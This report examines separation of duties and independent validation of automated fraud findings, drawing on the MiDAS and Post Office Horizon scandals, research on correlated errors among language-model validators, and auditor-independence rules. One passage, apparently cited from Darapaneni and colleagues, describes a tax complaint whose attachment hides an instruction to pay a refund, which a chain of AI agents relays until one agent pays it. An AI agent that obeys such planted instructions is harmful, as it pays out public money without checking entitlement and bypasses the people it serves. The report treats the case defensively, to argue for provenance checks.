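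Dynamic separation makes favours easier to trade, since two investigators who review each other's findings every day may stop looking closely. The payment device that Nash and Poland describe, the Racal-Guardata RGL250, combines both kinds of separation to make collusion harder. Its authorising officers belong to two teams, Green and Yellow, and every payment instruction needs approval from one officer in each. Managers activate only one or two officers per team each day. The clerks who type in the instructions don't log in, but even if an officer typed one in herself, someone else would have to give at least one of the two approvals.

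### Enforcing the rule in software

The rule is that approver(c) ≠ author(c) for every classification c. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a library of documents that AI agents consult. No one, however senior, may move a version they wrote from draft to published. ContextNest enforces this at the programming interface, where requests to change a document arrive. Hiding the "approve" button on the author's screen would be weaker, because the author could still send the request directly. The rule is off by default, though, and while it is off, new documents count as approved as soon as someone creates them. Buyers of such software should therefore check whether the rule is turned on.

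If the system checks only that the approver is not the author of the latest version, people can approve their own findings. Suppose Anna labels a claim as fraud, and Ben becomes the author of version 2 by correcting a spelling mistake in her reasons. Anna can now approve version 2, although the finding is hers. Nash and Poland's stricter rule lets a user perform a step on an item only if she has authority for that kind of step and has performed no other step on that item. Their software stores a list of steps with each item and records the ID of the user who completes each one. Before allowing another step, it checks that the user's ID does not appear against a different one. If someone later changes the data, the software can clear the steps that the change invalidates, so that staff have to repeat them.

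Nash and Poland allow one exception to this. The only authorised person in the office at lunchtime may have already handled the item, and if the software blocks her, she is likely to borrow a colleague's password. They therefore let a second authorised user redo the earlier step and take responsibility for it, so that the first user can perform the later one. This is reasonable for invoices, because a colleague can check the figures against the paper in a minute. It is riskier for fraud findings, because a colleague who signs without rereading the file lets Anna approve her own work. For classifications, the software should keep the name of everyone who has worked on the case and never replace one with another.

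The software compares accounts, so the rule works only if each account belongs to one person. If Anna also knows the password to a shared office account, she can label a claim from her own account and approve it from the shared one. ContextNest does not cover impersonation in its design and leaves this problem to other tools.

A chain of AI agents can defeat the purpose of the approver ≠ author rule even when every agent has its own account. In an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, a citizen sends a tax office a complaint with an attachment that contains a hidden instruction to pay a refund of 5,000 rupees and close the file. One agent summarises the attachment, a second reads the summary and requests the refund, and a third has the power to pay it. The instruction appears more authoritative each time one agent passes it to the next. Different agents request and make the payment, so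 approver ≠ author holds, but neither has checked whether the citizen is owed anything.

Part of their remedy is to record where each instruction came from and to ensure that no agent can pass on a power it doesn't have. The rule should also compare the agents' owners. If one team runs all three agents and can rewrite their instructions, the agents count as one party, and a second party has to approve the refund.

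### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find and punish fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. According to the *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS compared the benefits people had drawn with the wages their employers had reported, and if an employer gave only a quarterly total, it spread that total evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job and drew benefits for the other seven. MiDAS would show her earning $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the seven in which she truthfully reported no wages.

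MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. It treated certain answers, such as "I needed the money", as proof of fraud, even if the claimant had also denied giving false information on purpose. It also treated a failure to reply as proof, after 10 days for people who had chosen electronic messages and 14 days for those who used the post. Michigan law requires intent for a finding of fraud, but MiDAS had no means of judging it. It issued the finding and added a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded the money and could then intercept their tax refunds. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, faced a demand for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380.

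In the table of pairs, MiDAS fails first on scoring and confirming, because the same program could raise a suspicion, decide that it was true and act on it without anyone looking at the evidence. It also hid its own errors by counting a failure to answer the questionnaire as confirmation. Some claimants never received the questionnaire, because the agency kept writing to addresses from which its letters had already been returned.

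The agency wanted this automation. A contractor, CSG, recommended it partly to overcome the reluctance of staff, who thought a fraud finding too harsh on claimants. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) quotes a state report that described the system as designed to run "without human intervention". Yet staff took part in many cases, and the claimants who sued in federal court dropped their early allegation that the agency hardly ever used human review. Staff could open a case, enter a reply or make the finding, but when they made the finding they used the same decision rules as MiDAS. An officer who does this is a separate person but adds no evidence, just as a receiving clerk adds none by copying the quantity from the order.

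Appeals offered limited protection. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court recounts that Grant Bauserman protested a demand for $19,910 on time, but the state's hearing office sent his case back to the agency that had accused him. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before deciding his protest. In September it declared its findings void, and it later returned the money.

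### How many of the findings were wrong

The best-known figure comes from the agency's first review, which overturned 93% of 22,427 cases, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the number of reversals as 20,965. By August 2017 the agency had reviewed all 62,784 fraud findings from the MiDAS period that claimants had not appealed, and it published the totals in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had resolved and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had referred to an investigator.

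These rates don't show how many claimants had neither been overpaid nor committed fraud. According to the district court, the examiners overturned every finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire, so a reversal could mean only that the agency never had evidence of intent. The agency also said that most people whose findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS therefore often identified a real overpayment but wrongly labeled it fraud, which carried a penalty.

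The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped, but the agency did not choose at random which cases to refer, and 44% is still a very high reversal rate. Averaging wages seems to have caused errors by people as well as by the program. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), an interim count of cases with some staff involvement, reports that averaged wages featured in 72% of the reversals.

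It is also unclear how many findings the computer made alone. The agency's final count attributes 64% of the reviewed findings to the computer alone, but the district court cites an agency estimate that only about 14.8% potentially came from "auto-adjudication". The court noted that the parties used that term inconsistently, which may explain some of the difference. Outside reviewers confirmed the underlying fault. The U.S. Department of Labor found in November 2015 that the agency was deciding that claimants had lied without having staff assess their credibility or intent. In 2016 the state's Auditor General classified the agency's failure to gather evidence and explain its accusations as the most serious type of audit finding.

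### How the litigation ended

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, four months after claimants first sued in federal court, and trained staff now make the findings. According to *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), the agreement that settled the case in February 2017 made the new practice binding.

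Bauserman's own case, a class action in the state courts, took longer. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that the claimants could seek damages from the state for the alleged violation of their right to due process. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and the Michigan Court of Claims gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people share the money (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), far fewer than the roughly 40,000 whom the agency says it wrongly accused. The settlement covers only people who had to pay, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to be heard (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023).

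Cahoo and others sued agency staff and contractors separately in federal court, with less success. The district court refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused, because the claimants' experiences differed too much. In FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023), the appeals court granted immunity to the two remaining agency supervisors. It held that the four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before losing any money, and that no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. It did not decide whether the agency's questionnaires and notices were constitutional. Claims against two of the contractors were still pending then.

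## Choosing a validator whose mistakes differ from the generator's

Michigan's officers applied MiDAS's rules to MiDAS's data, so they could only repeat its mistakes. A second opinion helps only to the extent that it errs on different cases from the first. An agency choosing a validator should therefore find out how often it is wrong and, above all, how often it is wrong on the same claims as the generator.

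### The chance that both are wrong

Consider only the claimants who have done nothing wrong. Let p be the chance that the model flags one of them for fraud, and q the chance that the validator would approve such a flag. Let r be the correlation between the two errors. It is 0 if a mistake by the model tells us nothing about whether the validator will make one on the same claim, and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same claims. The chance that both fail, leaving an innocent claimant with a confirmed fraud label, is

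pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The first term is the chance that two unrelated mistakes coincide, and the second is the extra overlap. The formula is a rearrangement of the definition of correlation. To calculate correlation, you subtract pq from the chance that both fail, then divide by the product of the two standard deviations. For events that either happen or don't, these are √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)).

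Suppose p and q are both 0.10, so that each standard deviation is 0.3 and their product is 0.09.

| Correlation r | Calculation | Chance that both fail | Wrongly confirmed, per 10,000 innocent claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 + 0 × 0.09 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 | 5.5% | 550 |
| 1 | 0.01 + 1 × 0.09 | 10% | 1,000 |

The model alone would accuse 1,000 of these claimants. An independent validator clears 900 of them, and one with a correlation of 0.5 clears 450. At a correlation of 1 the validator clears nobody, so the check only adds cost and labels all 1,000 accusations "confirmed". *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the same formula to auditors of AI systems.

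The more accurate of two validators is sometimes the worse choice. Suppose validator A would approve 5% of undeserved flags and its mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 with the model's, while validator B would approve 15% with a correlation of 0.1. The model and validator would then both fail on 3.8% of innocent claimants with A and 2.6% with B. B catches more of the model's mistakes even though it makes three times as many as A. This calculation leaves out how often B rejects flags that claimants deserve, which the agency would still need to check.

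To estimate r, the agency needs a sample of claims whose truth it has established some other way, and it needs to have the model and the validator judge all of them separately. If the model and the validator are each wrong about 100 of the 1,000 innocent claimants in a sample, with 40 claimants in common, r is (0.04 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.33.

### Programs written apart that failed together

Engineers once hoped that separating programmers would be enough to make their errors independent. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar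 data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss it with each other. After each program had passed 200 random tests, they ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program.

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests, but this happened on 1,255. On two tests, eight programs failed.

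Four students compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles themselves, which can give a different answer once the computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180. The shared faults in the first analysis all involved programs from both universities, so having the same teachers doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

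Knight and Leveson tested only one small problem, and said that their result did not make N-version programming useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the pair accused some of them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that at the reliability needed where lives are at stake, no experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently, and that nobody is entitled to assume they do.

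Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the main run of a million tests, two or more programs failed together on 429, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agent systems and both had failures, 87 failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was to draw the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

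Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of the reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. A majority vote removes a mistake that only one program makes, but not one that two of the three share.

### How alike language models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the public leaderboard Helm. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages are not values of r, because they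 cover only the questions that both models got wrong. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies. An agency that buys the two best models may therefore get two that make similar mistakes.

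Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs fitted advertised jobs, a task closer to scoring benefit claims. They counted the gap between a model's rating and a person's as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of roughly 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because one unusual rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

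In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven model families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A panel of n validators whose errors have an average correlation of r carries about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent validators, so Kohli's nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise this above 1/r, or about 2.6.

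The majority answer of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The answer counted as right was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors are matters of opinion. But on another test, where the answers were fixed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes.

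Several of those models are now old, but newer ones also err together. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4, when checking facts, agreed on a wrong verdict 1.3 to 3.3 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, depending on the test. In an example from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models calculated the energy of a chemical reaction per mole, the usual unit, when the expected answer was per gram. All four gave the same figure, so comparing their answers could not have revealed the mistake.

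### Seven ways to make the errors differ

The table ranks seven ways to get a second opinion, from the most shared errors to the fewest. The order is a judgement, because no study has compared all seven on the same cases.

| Source of the second opinion | Main cost | Errors that remain shared |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in a fresh context | One extra run | Whatever the model doesn't know or habitually misreads |
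| Another model from the same family | An extra run and tests of the second model | Mistakes from similar training |
| A model from another family | A second supplier, contract and privacy review | Widespread misconceptions, hard cases, gaps in the file |
| A person reading the same file | Staff time and slower decisions | Hard cases, gaps in the file |
| Different evidence | Time to obtain it, and intrusion on the claimant | Faults common to both sources |
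| A deterministic test | Writing the rule and keeping it up to date | A mistaken rule, and anything the rule doesn't cover |
| A fact observed in the world | A visit or a long wait, where observation is possible at all | Mistakes about what the fact means |

A fresh context reduces self-attribution bias but adds no knowledge. Asking the question again in a different form also adds none. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested twelve models on multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders. Each model gave the same wrong answer in every order on some of the questions, from 12% to 27% depending on the model. An agency that treats stable answers as validated would accept all of these errors.

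A second model from the same family can correct some of the first one's mistakes, particularly if it is stronger. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to check the work of AI agents, then replaced it with GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model from the same family. Terra was better at finding the evidence that settled a question, but both models read requirements too literally. The comparison favoured Terra because the researchers had picked tasks on which Luna was known to have erred.

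The evidence on changing family is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of models that label products for online shops, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. With the 10% error rates used earlier, that difference would reduce the chance that both fail from 5.8% to 4.1%. Kohli found a smaller difference, from about 0.44 to 0.39, which would reduce the chance from 5.0% to 4.5%. In each of the three most similar pairs in his panel, the two models came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest, at 0.60. Changing family is probably worth a second contract when the stakes are high, but the agency should measure the correlation on its own claims before relying on it.

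People make more varied mistakes than models do. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as his nine models. This comparison favours the people, because it treats them as interchangeable and counts their majority answer as correct. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check mathematical proofs, describes two cases in which human markers noticed errors that a fairly strong model had missed. In one, the proof claimed a general result but established it only for a single value. The two cases were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens, though the models in the study did tend to accept far too many steps as correct.

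### A new reader of the same incomplete file

The first four ways change who reads the file but not what it contains. The Michigan claimant truthfully reported seven weeks without wages, but MiDAS had spread her $6,500 over all 13 weeks at $500 each. A second model from another company would compare her reports with these false figures, reason correctly from them, and conclude, as MiDAS did, that she had hidden seven weeks of earnings. A careful officer might wonder why 13 weekly figures were identical, but she couldn't learn from the file which weeks the claimant had worked.

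Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that a validator using a different model may still rely on the same incomplete record as the generator, and that a human reviewer can be in the same position if she sees only a summary written by the system she is checking.

A judge can't use a passage that the search didn't find. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects accuracy. One language model checked 293 claims, first against small collections built around the relevant evidence and then against full collections, including about 20 million passages from Wikipedia. With the standard search method, accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points lower on the full collections. More elaborate searches did not recover the loss.

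The system also made mistakes when no evidence was missing. With the small collections, it wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims, and the model had all the evidence for 33 of them. A different validator might have helped on those claims, though ten models from eight families also withheld a verdict on some claims when given identical evidence.

Models are also poor at noticing omissions. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) deleted a necessary step from worked solutions and asked models whether the answer followed. The models passed 78% to 99% of these solutions. The paper includes the caveat that a pass is defensible where a reader could infer the missing step. But the largest model flagged 29% of invented facts and only 5% of missing steps, so a validator of this kind is more likely to question something false in the file than to ask for something left out.

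Requiring the validator to quote its evidence doesn't solve the problem either. In *EviDial* (2026), three models each made 87 predictions about depression, and all three were right on the same 42, but the material properly supported only eight of those answers. Requiring the models to find a decisive quotation before answering did not reduce the rate of correct but unsupported answers.

As a simple safeguard, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose noting in each important record whether the observation behind it was complete, which population it came from, and what it leaves out and why. They cite a service that kept records of web pages and had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read them only in part. For 74 of these, the reading had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A secure log of such a reading would be accurate and tamper-proof but would cover only the first part of the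 page. In Michigan, the note "weekly wages estimated from a quarterly total" would have warned every later reader, human or machine, that the figures could not show when the claimant had worked.

### Adding evidence, tests and observed facts

The agency could resolve her case by asking the employer for its weekly payroll. Even the original model could then get the right answer, because the payroll would show that her wages stopped after week six. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) argues more generally that when critics share a blind spot, adding more of them cannot reduce errors below a certain level. Reducing them further requires something new, such as another source of evidence, human expertise or a formal check.

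The new source also has to be separate from the existing one. If the employer typed the wrong Social Security number into its payroll system, the weekly payroll and the quarterly return will both attribute a stranger's wages to the claimant. The agency also has to decide when to ask for more evidence. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) warns that average measures of independence, such as the number of effective votes, can miss a signal that helps mainly where one vote would change the panel's verdict. Close votes are therefore a natural place to seek more evidence, but an agency that sought it only there would never ask for this claimant's payroll, because the models' verdict that she was lying would be unanimous.

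A deterministic test applies a fixed rule, so the same input always gets the same answer. For example, the agency's software could block any fraud finding that rests on averaged wages. Such a test costs almost nothing to run, and a persuasive explanation can't change its result, but it has to test the right thing. A rule that adds up the 13 weekly figures and compares them with the employer's total would pass this claimant's record, because 13 averaged figures of $500 add up to the employer's total of $6,500.

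Someone also has to translate the requirement into a rule. *Theoria* (2026) describes a method for checking reasoning step by step. It acknowledges that an initial misreading, such as taking "at most" to mean "at least", can go undetected even when every later step passes.

Strict rules can also create errors. Pavlíček and colleagues' system required at least one passage that the model had marked as supporting before it accepted a verdict of "supported". On a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the model found the right passage and reasoned that it refuted the claim, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. The rule detected the contradiction but changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. On one of the three sets of claims, such rules lowered accuracy by six percentage points. A failed test should therefore send the case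 to somebody who can investigate it rather than automatically produce a new answer.

A validator who observes the facts directly is less likely to repeat the model's mistakes. The insurer's investigator who lifts the kitchen floor and finds wet joists doesn't depend on the claim file. But somebody has to make the visit, and a benefits agency that questions a claim from last spring can't go back to see whether the claimant was at work. Observation may also leave the main question open. An inspector who saw her behind a shop counter in week ten could have confirmed that she was working, but not that she meant to deceive the agency.

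### What developers publish about their validators

Buyers of an AI system will often struggle to learn how different its validator is from the generator. In August 2026 Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents, including 46 research papers. Most of the rest were technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They counted a validator as independent if the document showed that it was separate from the part of the system that acted or used meaningfully different evidence. They did not automatically count a second call to the same model as independent.

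Only 4 of the 63 documents clearly showed an independent validator. The evidence was partial in 36 and unclear in 20. In 2 the validator was evidently not independent, and in 1 the question did not apply. By comparison, 40 documents clearly described the tools an agent could use, and 37 clearly described how the system recorded its actions. Most of the 63 documents mentioned some kind of test, critic or reviewer, but few explained what separated it from the agent.

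These figures don't measure how common independent validation is. Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose documents with plenty of technical detail. One person did the main coding, and no second coder tested its reliability. Shi and DiFranzo also saw only what developers had published, and some systems may have had stronger controls that nobody described. Many of the research papers were about other topics.

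They recommend that developers state who or what validates the system's decisions, what evidence the validator receives, how that evidence differs from what the system used, and what happens when a check fails. A buyer can ask any supplier the same questions.

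## Deciding who appoints, pays and can overrule the validator

A supplier could answer all four of those questions well and still be able to dismiss the validator. Suppose the benefits agency hires a reviewer who checks fraud findings against employers' weekly payrolls, so his mistakes have little in common with the model's. If the manager who set the fraud threshold also renews his contract, the reviewer may hesitate to reject one finding after another. Even without threatening him, she can cut his hours or stop requesting payrolls because they cost too much. Anyone judging such an arrangement should ask who controls the validator's job, fee and access to evidence, as well as how good the validator is.

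### Five degrees of independence

The table lists the main choices, starting with the one that leaves the generator's side most control.

| Who validates | What the agency gains | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague in the team that built the model | Knowledge of the data and code, quick answers, little expense | The colleague shares the team's manager, targets and assumptions |
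| A separate unit under the same director | Developers can't appraise or reassign the validator | More staff, and a director who may still put savings first |
| A unit reporting outside the fraud department, for example to the board | The fraud director can't sack the validator or bury a report | Less contact with daily work, and the whole agency may want the same answer |
| An outside firm that the agency chooses | Staff with no career to protect at the agency, and experience from other clients | A fee, weeks of learning, and a firm that wants to be hired again |
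| An outside firm that a third party assigns | The agency can't shop for a lenient firm | Someone has to run and fund the assignments, and the firm may know little about benefits |

The checks are not listed in order of quality. At Barings, the internal auditors objected to Leeson's double role, while the outside auditors for 1994 did not. An internal unit that the board protects may be more independent than an outside firm that earns half its income from one client.

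Validators further down the table usually have less expertise. A colleague on the team knows that the agency changed its claim form in March, so he won't mistake April's jump in fraud scores for a wave of fraud. An outsider might take weeks to learn about the change. The agency can give an outsider some of this knowledge by having the developers answer the validator's questions in writing, as long as the developers can't edit the validator's report or decide which questions are relevant.

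### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should appoint and pay a checker comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that might pollute heavily must submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure what comes out of its chimneys and drains. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly put 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

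The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was probably less than an honest audit cost.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
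- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants under the old rules. About 56% of the repeated readings were within the legal limit, but auditors had reported that about 85% were, so about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The auditors' figures for dust and soot were especially suspicious. They put 73% of plants just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), while the repeated readings put only 19% there.

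The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. About three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year, but the result held when the researchers adjusted for differences between the plants that submitted audits and those that didn't.

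Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but a comparison between years is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison between plants. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeated readings, for example, an auditor could take the higher pay and still invent the figures.

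They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and that the cleaner air and water were worth $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

The benefits agency could copy much of this. An outside body could assign reviewers to fraud findings, pay them the same whether they confirm or reject, and have another investigator repeat one finding in five. Paying reviewers for accuracy would be harder, because nobody can check a claimant's intent by measurement, as a college can when it measures the same chimney again within two weeks. Reviewers paid for agreeing with a second investigator might learn to guess what that investigator would say.

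### Horizon, where the accuser also prosecuted

In 1999, Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Faults in Horizon sometimes made a branch's accounts show losses when no money was missing. According to the *Introduction* (2025) to the first volume of the public Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the Post Office used these figures to demand money from the postmasters who ran the branches. Between 2000 and autumn 2013, it also prosecuted postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales for theft, fraud or false accounting.

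The Post Office was therefore the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. It treated a loss recorded in Horizon as proof of a loss in the branch. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that some senior employees knew, or should have known, that the first version of Horizon could be wrong, but that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Many hundreds of people were wrongly convicted, and many thousands were wrongly held responsible for losses.

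Duncan Atkinson KC, the inquiry's expert on prosecutions, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023) that when the police investigate, someone independent of the investigator decides whether to bring charges in all but the least serious or complex cases. Scottish Legal News' *Post Office policies did not ensure compliance with investigation and prosecution laws* reports his finding that, for a significant period, the Post Office's policies did not reliably ensure independent charging decisions or proper disclosure of evidence.

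The courts might have caught the errors, but they heard about Horizon's reliability from its supplier, Fujitsu. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who helped build Horizon, gave evidence in several prosecutions, including the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, who was jailed while pregnant. An expert witness owes his duty to the court and must disclose facts that help the defence. Post Office Scandal's *Gareth Jenkins* quotes him telling the inquiry that as a Fujitsu employee he "was effectively part of the Post Office prosecution team".

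Jenkins also said he did not learn of his duties as an expert until 2020, although the BBC's *What we learned from IT expert at Post Office inquiry* describes a 2005 letter that set them out. Ruddick's *What did we learn from Gareth Jenkins' four days of evidence?* reports that police were investigating him on suspicion of perjury when he gave this evidence. No charges had been brought by then. His account of what lawyers told him therefore calls for caution, but nobody disputes that he worked for the company whose product he was vouching for.

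A separate prosecutor would not have been enough. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, public prosecuting authorities independent of the Post Office brought the cases, and the inquiry found that they too relied on Horizon data in most or all of them. Some Fujitsu employees had known before the system's launch that it could produce false losses, so an effective validator would have needed both a separate employer and access to what the supplier knew.

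The inquiry has not finished. Its first volume covers the effects on victims and their compensation. In July 2026 Williams wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he was "still some months away" from completing the rest, and the report had still not appeared when Rowe described the police investigation later that year in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. Atkinson's conclusions are expert evidence to the inquiry, which has yet to publish its own detailed findings on the prosecutions. By 30 September 2026 the compensation schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

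### Who may certify under European and New York law

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending and public benefits. Article 43 sets out who must assess such a system before it goes on the market. Under internal control, the provider (usually the developer) examines its own quality procedures and technical documents and declares that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the alternative, a notified body (an outside organisation approved by national authorities) examines these procedures and documents.

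Most of the uses the Act lists, including credit scoring and decisions to grant or reclaim benefits, require only internal control. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied recognised technical standards or specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body, which it can usually choose itself. AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment rules for those products, which often require an outside body.

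A developer that certifies its own credit-scoring model is reviewing its own work, which the accountants' self-review rule warns about. EU lawmakers accepted this, at least at first, because professional certifiers had little experience with such systems. That concern is fair, and the AI Act lets the European Commission extend outside assessment later. Authorities can also investigate a system once it is in use, but until they do, a lender that buys a certified model may have only the developer's assurance that it meets the Act's requirements.

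The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. Under the city's rules, an auditor isn't independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or have a financial interest in either.

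These conditions resemble the SEC's independence principles, but they let the employer or the vendor choose and pay the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old rules. The required test only compares how often the tool favours candidates of different sexes, races and ethnicities, so a tool that rejected candidates at random could pass.

A requirement for an independent auditor does little if nobody checks whether the employer has hired one, and enforcement has been weak. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reviewed the work of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which relied mainly on complaints. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's telephone helpline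 about hiring tools never reached the department.

### Authority to stop a decision

A validator who can only advise depends on someone else to act. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) also reports a second experiment, which doubled government inspections from about two to four a year per plant. Inspectors cited more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers think the effect was weak because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty. In the audit experiment pollution did fall, mainly at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to close or cut off from electricity.

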